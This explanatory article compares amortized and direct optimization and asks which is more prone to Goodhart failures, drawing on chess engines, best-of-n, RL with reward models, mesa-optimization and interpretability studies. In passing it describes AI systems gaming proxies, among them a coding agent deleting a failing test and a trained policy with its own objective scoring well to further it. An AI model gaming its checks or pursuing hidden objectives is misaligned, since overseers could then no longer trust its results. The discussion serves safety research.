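# Amortized and direct optimization, and which is more prone to Goodhart failures

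## Two ways to optimize, and the problem of imperfect scores

Optimization means finding the available option that scores highest on some measure. In direct optimization, a computer waits for a particular case, then lists candidate answers, scores them, and keeps the best. In amortized optimization, a training program adjusts a function on many past cases until the function gives good answers, and the computer then just evaluates that function on each new case. This method is called amortized because the computation done in training is spread over many later uses.

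Nearly all modern machine learning uses amortized optimization, though strong systems often add some search. Whether the two kinds behave differently matters because the score being optimized seldom measures exactly what people want. A company that trains a chatbot wants helpful answers, but it can only compute a score that usually rises when answers are helpful. Optimizing that score hard enough can make it stop tracking helpfulness. AI safety researchers disagree about whether search or training makes this worse.

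### A chess program that searches, and one that does not

A search-based chess program builds a tree from the current position, containing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on as far as time allows. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backward to the current position, assuming each player will choose their best move. Then it plays the move with the best resulting score, and it searches again for its next move. Stockfish, which most people consider the strongest chess engine, works roughly like this, with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning that skips branches that cannot change the result.

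AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero use Monte Carlo tree search. Braun (2026) explains the method clearly in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* while building a small implementation. For any position, a neural network estimates who will win and gives a probability for each legal move. Each pass through the tree starts at the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest sum of two terms, the average value found so far below that move and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the move is visited more often. When a pass reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the program carries the value back along the path. After hundreds or thousands of passes, the program prefers the moves with the most visits. In Braun's example, the network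 at first gives a high probability to a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply, the estimate for that branch falls, and later passes go to a safer move.

A network can also play with no tree at all. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, took games that Leela had played against itself, examining 600 positions per move, and trained a network of 191 million parameters to predict from the position alone how the search had distributed its visits over the legal moves. To play, the program runs this network once and picks the move with the highest probability. It never tries a move out. A function of this sort, from a situation to an action, goes by the name of policy, and training a policy to produce in one pass what a search would have selected is distillation. The one-pass player reached a rating of 2,374 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points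 means that the stronger player takes about three quarters of the points. (Elo figures from different tournaments do not compare well, so the ones in this section are best read within a single study.)

### The formulas

Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for an action, and $U(s,a)$ for the score that an action gets in that situation. The direct optimizer returns

$$a_{\text{direct}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} U(s,a),$$

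that is, whichever action makes $U$ largest for the $s$ at hand. In chess $s$ is the position, $a$ a move, and $U$ the estimated chance of winning after that move. No program can check everything in a game of any size, so a real search only approximates the maximum.

The amortized optimizer needs a dataset of $N$ solved cases, pairs $(s_i, a_i^{*})$ of a situation and a good action for it. It has a function $f_\phi$, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $\phi$ (the weights). Training looks for the weights that make the average error small:

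$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(a_i^{*}, f_\phi(s_i)\big), \qquad a_{\text{amortized}}(s) = f_{\phi^{*}}(s).$$

Here $L$ is a loss, which measures how far the function's answer is from the recorded one. For continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it may be a squared distance. For chess moves, it is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded move. After training, the computer only evaluates $f_{\phi^{*}}$. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) calls this kind of model fully amortized and defines it as one that maps the case to a solution without access to the objective.

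Sometimes there are no solved cases to copy. Amos gives a second recipe for that situation, in which training adjusts the weights to do well on the score itself, averaged over situations. He writes it for a cost to minimize; turned round for a score to maximize, it is

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,U(s, f_\phi(s))\,\big].$$

Reinforcement learning (RL) belongs here. In RL, a policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and training changes its weights to make highly rewarded actions more probable. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives a good argument for why one might use both recipes in turn. A network that has learned chess by imitating a search has two handicaps when it plays without search. The search's visit counts are only a noisy guide to which move wins most often for a player who won't search on later moves, and the training games came from a stronger player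 who reached different positions. RL on the network's own games, with rewards based on wins, draws and losses, removes both handicaps.

The second recipe matters for what follows because a policy trained by RL never evaluates $U$ when it runs, even though $U$ shaped all of its weights.

### Where the terms come from

The word "amortized" came into this field from statistics, specifically Bayesian inference, which works backwards from observations to their probable causes. The usual inference algorithms start from scratch each time. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described a class of algorithms that learn in advance how to run a model backwards, so that they can answer later questions quickly.

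In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) argued that people do something similar. They called the standard algorithms "memoryless" because answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. As a contrast, they pointed to a well-known picture of a dalmatian made of blotches. Most people struggle to make out the dog at first but see it instantly the next time, so the visual system is probably not repeating the original work. Their experiment asked 146 people to guess which officers in a military hierarchy had taken bribes, given the odds that an officer defects when his superior does. One question was part of a harder one. When people got the easier question first, their answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one (a modest correlation of 0.28), but the correlation disappeared when the order was reversed.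 In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had answered the easier one first.

Machine learning took up the idea quickly, especially in the variational autoencoder, a generative model in which a network estimates the hidden causes of each image in one pass. Amos notes that researchers in control and RL had been doing the same thing for years under other names. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) connected the two literatures by sorting RL algorithms into two groups. Iterative algorithms work out an answer separately for each state, while amortised algorithms learn one function for all states. Planning methods, which use a model of the environment to try out sequences of actions, were mostly iterative. Model-free methods, which learn a policy or a table of values from experience without such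 a model, were mostly amortised. The match is good but imperfect, as *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) acknowledges.

Beren Millidge, the first author of the 2020 paper, brought the distinction to AI safety in posts he published in 2022, while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. In them he replaced "iterative" with "direct", and the new term stuck. He defined direct optimization using variational inference, as a choice of parameters $\theta$ for a probability distribution. The first version of his formula had an argmax over the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which would select the worst possible fit. The later version has an argmin. Readers also noticed that the amortized formula minimized over $\phi$ but called the result $\theta$, and one of them asked why a definition whose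 main example is a chess program searching a tree should be about fitting parameters at all.

Another complaint was that the divergence compares a distribution over $\theta$ with a joint distribution over $\theta$ and the data $x$. This is harmless because, with $x$ fixed, the expression differs from the proper one by the constant $\log p(x)$, so the same $\theta$ minimizes both. None of these mistakes affects the idea. The formulas above correct them much as readers proposed, and use actions and scores in place of posterior parameters.

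### What each kind costs, and what more computing buys

A direct optimizer does its full computation for every case, while an amortized one does an enormous amount once, in training, and very little afterwards. Amos gives an example from a variational autoencoder that learns images of handwritten digits. Solving a batch of 1,024 small optimization problems from scratch takes 8 seconds, and the trained network produces solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Training the autoencoder involves solving a batch at every step, so the whole run takes hours with the network and would take a month without it.

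In chess the up-front bill can be startling. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish score 15.3 billion moves from human games, at 50 milliseconds a move, which comes to about 8,864 days on a single processor. Their networks of up to 270 million parameters then learned to predict those scores. (The main models rate every legal move and play the best, so they sit a little awkwardly between the two kinds, as many real systems do. A variant that names a move in one pass also played, less well.)

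At run time, direct optimization takes more computing than amortized optimization. *CHSM8* (2026) reports timings for ChessLFM, a chess model by Labonne that can play with or without its own search. Without search, it took 24 milliseconds per move and was rated 1,687. With search, it took 759 milliseconds and was rated 2,001. Search therefore used about thirty times as much computing and raised the rating by some 310 points.

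Answers that take less compute also tend to be worse. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) uses the term "amortization gap" for what a model loses by predicting a solution in one step instead of optimizing it fully.

More computing helps each kind in its own way. A direct optimizer can use it immediately, on the case in front of it, by looking at more candidates or looking further ahead, with no change to any weights. Braun's results show this unusually cleanly, because he ran one fixed network of 6.3 million parameters at five settings:

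| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Each rating comes from 100 games against a version of Stockfish with a fixed budget, so the margin of error is about 50 points either way. The first hundred searches added nearly 800 points, and the last tenfold increase added 137. The gains were shrinking but had not stopped at the highest setting tested, which Braun estimates at under five seconds of thinking.

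An amortized optimizer can use more computing only through training, with a larger network, more steps or more data. Ruoss and colleagues found that going from 9 million parameters to 136 million raised the rating in their own tournament from 2,025 to 2,259, and that doubling the size again raised it to 2,299. The extra computing improves the network's match to the training data.

With unlimited computing, the two methods would produce different results. The direct optimizer would find whatever action truly maximizes $U$, however strange. In chess, given only the rules, it would play perfectly. The amortized optimizer would become the best possible model of its training data, so its moves would be as good or as mediocre as the ones it learned from. Monroe and colleagues show this with a single architecture. The network they trained on Leela's searches plays very strong chess. When they trained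 the same architecture on ordinary people's online games, with the players' ratings as an extra input, the result was Maia-3, which predicts the move a person actually played 57.1% of the time. A perfect Maia-3 would blunder as often as people do. Ruoss and colleagues similarly think their own method is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labelled its data. Against other programs on the chess site Lichess, their largest network rated 2,299, while the Stockfish setting that had labelled the data rated 2,713.

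Computation can also produce new training data. The AlphaZero method trains a policy on the output of a search, uses the improved policy to guide the next search, and trains again on the results. Braun's run played 3.25 million games this way in two and a half days, starting from random weights. RL does something similar whenever the policy's own attempts become its next training data. The "best model of the data" limit holds for a fixed dataset. When the dataset keeps growing towards whatever scores well, the trained policy can end up much closer to what the direct optimizer would have chosen, including choices nobody wanted.

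### Scores that stand in for something else

Chess is a forgiving example because winning is clearly defined. Even so, chess programs optimize an estimate of the chance of winning, and the move with the best estimate doesn't always lead to a win. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues converted every such report to a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five got the same score. Because their program couldn't rank the winning moves, it sometimes switched from one winning plan to another, and occasionally drew or lost from a winning position. They worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the moves in such positions. The problem was a lack of detail at the top of the score's range, rather than the program gaming the score.

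A proxy is a computable score that stands in for the true objective, which is what people want. For a language model, the true objective might be an accurate and useful answer, but nobody can compute how accurate and useful an answer is. So developers build a reward model as a proxy. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer people prefer in each pair, and train a network to predict those preferences. The network can then score any answer. Some of its scores will be wrong, and an answer that scores well because of such an error is called an exploit.

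A developer who has a reward model $R$ can use it in either of the two ways. One is best-of-$n$. The language model as it stands before any of this, the base policy $\pi_0$, writes $n$ answers to a prompt $x$, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the winner:

$$y_{\text{best-of-}n} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n} R(x, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x).$$

Best-of-$n$ is direct optimization over a small, random set of candidates. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged, and each answer takes $n$ times as much compute. RL instead uses the reward model's scores to adjust the weights until the language model's answers score well on average. After training, the model writes one answer per prompt without using the reward model. Both methods start from the same model and use the same flawed score, so they are a natural pair for comparing direct and amortized optimization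 by experiment.

What can go wrong in both has a name from economics. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government leans on them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Take a call centre that wants its customers' problems solved. Solved problems are hard to count, so the manager counts calls finished per hour and pays a bonus on the count. To begin with the count is a fair guide, since competent clerks do get through more calls. Then the clerks discover that the quickest way to finish a difficult call is to transfer it or cut it off. The count climbs, and the customers ring back angrier. (There are several distinct mechanisms by which a proxy can fail under pressure, and the call centre shows only one of them.)

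One clerk in that call centre might work out on every call which way of ending it will be fastest. Another might never think about the bonus but, after a year of being paid by the number of calls, have a habit of transferring anything complicated. The first is a direct optimizer of the manager's proxy, and the second is an amortized one. It isn't obvious which of them serves the customers worse, or which the manager would catch first.

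The same uncertainty applies to AI systems. Millidge argues that trained policies are probably safer than search, because a policy repeats and extends what worked in training rather than searching for the highest score in each new situation. A search with enough compute can end up arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. The opposing view is that training against a flawed score is just as much a search for high scores, only earlier and over the weights. On this view, the resulting policy exploits the flaws as readily as a search would, but does so as a learned habit, with no list of scored candidates to inspect.

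## Hard cases for the distinction

The definitions fit a program that only searches and a network that outputs an answer without searching, but most strong systems do some of both. Ruoss and colleagues describe their chess networks as playing without explicit search, since the program never looks ahead to the opponent's reply. But the program still rates every legal move, roughly thirty in an average position, and plays the one with the highest rating. By the definition, it is a direct optimizer with a very short list of options, though the score it maximizes comes from an amortized network.

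### Engines in which a network guides a search

AlphaZero and Leela combine the two kinds on purpose. A policy network suggests moves, a value network estimates who will win, and the tree search uses both. Ruoss and colleagues also entered the parts separately in one tournament, with these ratings:

| Engine | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Both, with 400 passes of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
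| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A value network can only rate positions, so a program that plays with it alone must try each legal move and compare the results, which amounts to a search one move deep. The columns therefore range from no comparison of moves to a little to a lot.

The complete engine is a direct optimizer because it chooses each move by comparing the value network's estimates for the candidates. Its policy and value networks are both amortized, but their errors have different effects. A bad suggestion from the policy network mostly means that the engine needs more search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected thousands of positions in which Leela's policy network prefers the wrong move, and the full engine still found the winning move once it had enough search. A bad estimate from the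 value network is more serious because the search maximizes that estimate. More search helps only if it reaches positions that the network judges correctly, or the end of the game.

### Models that reason, and models that write programs

A language model that reasons at length before it answers is harder to classify as an amortized or a direct optimizer. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) per pass through the network, and the program that runs it contains no search. But each token becomes input to later passes, so the model can do in text what may not fit in a single pass. It can propose an approach, try it on a small case, drop it and start on another. Sandmann and colleagues adopt François Chollet's description of the language model as a policy guiding a search through possible chains of reasoning. RL with checkable rewards then distils the successful chains back into the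 weights.

If this is a search, it needs a score, and it matters where the score comes from. In best-of-$n$ the program calls the reward model on every candidate. In a chain of reasoning, the model abandons an approach because later tokens, which the same weights produce, call it a mistake. The checker that rewarded the model in training is usually absent. The exception is a model that can call the checker itself, such as a coding model that runs the tests and revises its code until they pass. So a reasoning model is amortized token by token and often direct over the whole text, and the score it applies there is mostly its own. (Even this assumes that the written steps do the work. A network might settle on an answer early and write the steps afterwards.)

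A model can also write a program that does the searching. Suppose a hospital manager asks for a nursing rota, and the model writes a short solver that minimizes the wage bill subject to constraints. Writing the code is amortized optimization, but running it is almost purely direct, and the solver follows exactly the objective and constraints the model wrote. If the model forgot the rule that nurses need rest between shifts, the solver may well return a rota in which a night shift runs straight into a morning one, because that rota is cheap. If the model had written the rota directly, it would more likely have imitated ordinary rotas, which include rest periods.

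This arrangement involves two imperfect scores, the one used to train the model and the one the model wrote for the solver. The manager can at least have someone read the second.

### A policy distilled from best-of-n

Suppose a developer runs best-of-$n$ on many prompts and trains the policy to produce the winning answers directly. The finished policy is amortized because it answers in one pass without running the reward model, but it was trained only on the answers that the reward model scored highest.

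A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $F(r)$ be the fraction of the base policy's answers to a prompt that score below $r$. Provided no single answer is very common, best-of-$n$ returns an answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \approx n\,F\big(R(x,y)\big)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y \mid x),$$

because any of the $n$ draws could be $y$, and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. This is the distribution that the distilled policy learns to imitate. Say the base policy writes some exploit once in a thousand answers, and the reward model rates it above everything else. Best-of-100 returns the exploit whenever it turns up among the hundred draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. A perfect imitator would write it 9.5% of the time in a single pass. If the developer then repeats the whole procedure starting from the distilled policy, the result matches best-of-10,000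 from the original, and the exploit appears in practically every answer.

Real networks imitate imperfectly, and their errors might remove the exploit or spread it to other prompts. Still, a policy can reproduce the answers of a very heavy search without comparing any options at run time. "Amortized" correctly describes how such a policy computes, but not how much optimization went into it.

### Search inside a single network

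A network might also run a search internally while producing a single answer. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, meaning an optimizer produced by another optimizer, in this case training. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible plans, policies or actions according to some objective. He expects training to favour such systems because search is a fairly simple procedure that generalizes well. Storing a way of finding answers takes less room than storing an answer for every situation.

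Millidge thought it unlikely that networks with 2022 architectures would learn to search internally, because one pass through a typical network has a fixed number of steps and cannot loop or branch as a tree search does. Critics replied that nobody knows which arrangements of weights amount to a search, and that a network's lack of explicit loops is weak evidence against one.

A network's behavior doesn't show whether it searches or relies on a large set of heuristics. As Hubinger pointed out, the two kinds of network can give the same answer on every training case and then different answers on new ones. So researchers have looked inside networks that play games, where they know what planning should look like.

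#### Chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without its tree search. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version fails. Each puzzle has a single best line of play, which includes at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. For each puzzle they made a second position with one small change, such as a missing piece. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its internal numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. If the output changes a lot, the network was using whatever those numbers encoded.

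Swapping the network's tenth-layer numbers for the square where the player's second move would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The same swap on the most influential of the 61 ordinary squares in each puzzle cut them by an average of only 0.55. One component of the network carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its type in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, identified the player's second move correctly 92% of the time, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

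That is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line. Jenner's team did not test whether it compares several lines, which is what would make it a search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this question using 609 puzzles in which the network has no clear preference between two good moves. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as expected if it weighs the two against each other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, but concluded that these results could not distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

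Even when a network does look ahead, the result may not decide its move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 such cases, repeated Jenner's tests on them, and found the same signs of look-ahead. The network had apparently computed the right line and then played something else, usually a quiet move instead of a sacrifice.

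The late layers seemed to favor safe play, so the researchers pushed the activations the other way, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Flawed training targets can't explain the losses, because the training search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move when run on these puzzles. A bias toward safe play that suits ordinary games had apparently carried over to positions where it was wrong.

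#### Sokoban

The Sokoban results come closer to showing a search. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by RL without a model of its rules. Its network is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its state back in as input, and it runs its three layers three times before every move. The paper counts this as planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

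They trained probes to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Drawn on the board, the predictions form connected routes that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and change when a route turns out to be blocked. To check that the agent uses these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and wrote the long one into the network's state. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts when it changed the agent's own path and in 80.6% when it changed a box's path. Random changes of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

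The agent also plans better with more time. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes they read off predicted its later actions more accurately. The agent began to benefit from waiting at about the point in training when the routes became readable. The ability to use more computation on the case at hand, without changing the weights, is a mark of direct optimization.

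Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Some groups of its internal numbers, called path channels, record the direction in which a box or the player will move from each square. The weights linking the channels extend a route one square at a time, so they encode where each push leads, which is part of a model of the game. Where a route hits an obstacle, negative numbers travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can grow. Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

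This network proposes, rejects and replaces plans, which is hard to call anything but search. There is less evidence that it computes an explicit score. The route with stronger activations suppresses its rival.

#### Rules, and room for search

Some networks solve planning-like problems without comparing candidate solutions. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer network on worked Sudoku solutions. Near its output they found a small set of neurons that each detect when only one digit can still go in a particular cell, then promote that digit. The neurons apply a rule and compare no candidates, so this step is clearly amortized computation.

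A transformer with a fixed number of layers can still search many steps ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction with $k$ layers that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead on a graph, so six layers reach 9 steps and ten layers reach 129. Training can find this solution, at least on carefully chosen examples with the intermediate steps written out. That result does not show whether ordinary training on ordinary text produces anything similar.

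### What these methods can and cannot show

Probes are the weakest of the methods. A probe that predicts a future move shows that the information can be extracted, but the probe may be computing part of the prediction itself. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) repeats the standard criticism that a probe's accuracy reflects both what the network encodes and what the probe can learn, so it depends on the probe's size and training data. This makes Jenner's comparison with a random network important, along with a similar one in which Bush's team trained probes on the bare picture of the board. A network can also contain information it doesn't use. Cruz could read the opponent's replies from Leela's internal numbers, but swapping those numbers gave no clear sign that they affected the move.

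Interventions are better evidence, since researchers change the network and observe the effect on its output. They can still miss a function spread over many components, and they apply only to the cases researchers chose. Jenner's team picked puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so their results are little evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game. A negative result would prove even less. Researchers know what form a plan would take in chess and Sokoban and can probe for it, but nobody has comparable knowledge for a language model asked to write a business letter.

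A bigger gap for Goodhart's law is that none of these studies establishes what score an inner search maximizes. In Sokoban this hardly matters, because the reward and the goal are nearly the same. In a language model trained on a flawed reward model, it could matter a great deal whether an inner search optimizes for helpful answers, for high scores from the reward model, or for something else that correlated with both in training.

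### Neighbouring distinctions

The distinction overlaps with several others, including the one in Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019). The essay separates selection, in which a process can try many options and discard most of them, from control, in which a process gets one attempt and must steer as it goes, as a guided missile does. A chess engine does both, since it selects among moves in its search tree and controls the game on the board. Training selects among weights, and the resulting policy may then be used for control. Direct and amortized optimization differ in when the work of finding an answer is done, whereas Demski's distinction depends on whether a process can take back its attempts.

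A mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that was produced by training. Stockfish is not one, because people wrote its search. The Sokoban network is a fair candidate, but Hubinger's definition also requires an objective that the search follows, which is the part of the definition with the least evidence.

Oliver Sourbut's distinction between deliberation and reaction probably comes closest. A deliberating system generates several proposals, promotes some over others, and acts on the result, while a reacting one goes straight from situation to action. The distinction covers what happens at the moment of decision, but not which score shaped a reaction, which is the main thing one would want to know about a distilled policy.

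Finally, the split between model-based and model-free RL matches the split between direct and amortized optimization only roughly. Best-of-$n$ sampling searches at run time without a model of an environment. A developer could also train a policy entirely inside a simulated world and then use it without planning, which would make it model-based in training and amortized at run time. The Sokoban agent learned part of a model through model-free training.

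### Two types or a spectrum

Millidge treats direct and amortized optimization as different in kind, because direct optimization maximizes a score while amortized optimization models a distribution of solutions. He still expects advanced systems to combine them. Some of his readers accept the distinction but see the two as ends of a spectrum. They place people somewhere in the middle, since people act on habit most of the time and plan when a problem is new and important.

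Others doubt that amortized and direct optimization differ in type. They argue that anything can be described as modelling a distribution, including the choices of a perfect planner. A language model set to pick its most probable next token also takes a maximum, and a network could in principle learn a search algorithm from data. In their view, Millidge mistakes the way today's networks happen to generalize for a property of amortized optimization itself.

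Choosing the most probable token maximizes over the model's own probabilities, whereas Goodhart's law concerns maximizing a proxy, so one has to say what a system maximizes before calling it a direct optimizer. Learned search is a stronger objection, and the Sokoban work largely supports it. An amortized policy can come to contain a direct optimizer, so knowing how a network was trained does not tell you how it computes.

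A spectrum describes run-time behaviour better than a two-way split, because a program can compare two candidates, thirty, or a hundred thousand, and no particular number marks a change in kind. But a spectrum based on run-time comparisons puts every distilled policy at the same end, whether its teacher chose among two candidates or ten thousand, and those two policies could respond very differently to a flawed score. Any single scale will have this problem, because it has to represent both the history of the weights and the computation at run time with one number.

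### Three questions to ask of any system

It works better to ask separately whether the proxy shaped the weights, whether the system uses the proxy at run time, and whether the network contains its own estimate of the proxy. We can answer the first question from training records and the second from the code that runs the system. The third may need the kind of work that Jenner's and Bush's teams did, and for large language models the answer will often be a guess.

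| System | Did the proxy shape the weights? | Does the system consult it at run time? | Does the network carry its own estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ from an untouched base policy | No | Yes, for every candidate | Not as a result of this proxy |
| Policy distilled from best-of-$n$ | Yes, by choosing the examples | No | Possibly |
| Policy trained by RL on a reward model | Yes | No | Often |
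| AlphaZero-style engine | Yes, through the search that supplies training moves | Yes, at each new position | Yes, by design |
| Reasoning model trained with a checker | Yes | Only if it can call the checker | Probably, since it chooses among its own attempts |
| Model that writes a solver | Usually | The solver consults a score that the model wrote | Possibly |

A developer can also sample several responses from a policy already trained by RL and use the same reward model to select one. The answers to the first two questions are then both yes, and the search starts from a policy that RL has already shifted towards the reward model's mistakes.

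The third question has two parts, because a network can contain an estimate of its future reward without using it to choose actions. Many RL methods train a network to predict its future reward as well as to choose actions, so the estimate exists by construction. Leela has one in its value network, which shares most of its layers with the policy. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the puzzles where the policy lost the winning move, the value network rated the position after that move above the position after the move the policy chose. In those puzzles, the estimate was good enough to correct the choice of move, but the policy didn't follow it.

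The estimate can also be of the wrong objective. Hubinger's example on AXRP is a network that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. It might learn to reach the exit or to reach the arrow, and its performance on these mazes can't distinguish the two. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, the network may skillfully navigate to the arrow instead of the exit. If a language model searches internally against an estimate like that, removing the reward model at run time doesn't stop the search, and the language model's mistakes may not match any that the developers know about in the reward model.

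## How pressure on a proxy turns into failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a proxy can fail under optimization into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The definitions don't depend on how the optimizer computes its answers, so each kind can occur in a search or in a trained policy. Several kinds often occur together.

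### The four kinds

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the true objective plus some error, the option with the highest score probably has a high true value, but it probably also has an error in its favor. So with any inexact measure, the true value of the top-scoring option is usually lower than its score.

Searches over prompts show the effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions and a program scored them on a small set of test questions. The best one replaced the current version if it scored higher. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions kept out of the search. The gap shrank to 1 to 5 points with 256 test questions.

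Trained policies have the same problem. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a common procedure that fits a model of outcomes to past data, then trains a policy to maximize the predicted outcomes. Even when the model is very accurate on its training data, the policy can exploit the model's errors, which makes the policy's predicted value much higher than its real value.

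Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike the ones where people checked the proxy. The proxy may be a simplification that works only in the usual range, or its relationship to the goal may itself change outside that range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a search fails. A program fits a straight line to the outcomes of past treatments, whose levels were random numbers between 0 and 1. It then picks the level with the best predicted outcome, which is 1, but the actual outcome there is zero. The line's average error on the past data can still be arbitrarily small, because the region where outcomes are bad can be so narrow that few past treatments fell in it.

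Answer length is the usual example for policies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suppose that longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data. The reward model then scores longer answers higher even past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

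Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimizer raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Suppose answers are good because they are informative, and informative answers tend to be long. A policy that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without making them more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example shows how this can happen in a search. A planning program might choose sites using a map of wind speeds from before anyone built there. Even if the map is accurate, the windmills slow the wind, so a dense layout produces less power than the program predicted. In the crudest version, the optimizer changes the measurement directly, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades or a coding agent deletes a failing test.

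Manheim and Garrabrant apply this kind only to interventions, not to selection, which matters for comparing search with training. Best-of-$n$ chooses among answers the base policy has already written, and the long ones still tend to be informative. A policy trained by RL can start writing long answers that are uninformative. Best-of-$n$ avoids this problem only under moderate pressure, because a large enough $n$ will also turn up rare answers that are long and uninformative.

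Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. If an employer's program picks the job application with the highest score, applicants who know how the scoring works will tailor their applications to it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had a conflicting goal from agents whose incentives the regulator created. The second group includes the call-centre clerks and the people who, in a possibly legendary story from colonial India, bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. With a trained policy, the adversary could be the policy itself, if it has acquired its own objective and scores well in training to further it. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, but expected that later systems might.

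*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that its regressional category stretches Goodhart's law beyond its original meaning. The second objection has some force, since ordinary noise makes the chosen option worse than its score suggested, but not worse than an average option. But any optimizer with an imperfect score faces regressional error, so it is a useful baseline for the other categories.

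### The winner's curse

Statisticians and economists studied regressional error long before it had that name. In an auction for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, the bidder who overestimates its value the most tends to win, and so tends to lose money. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an analyst who picks the option with the highest noisy estimate tends to overestimate its value in the same way. If three options are all worth zero and the analyst estimates each with a random error of standard deviation 1, each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average.

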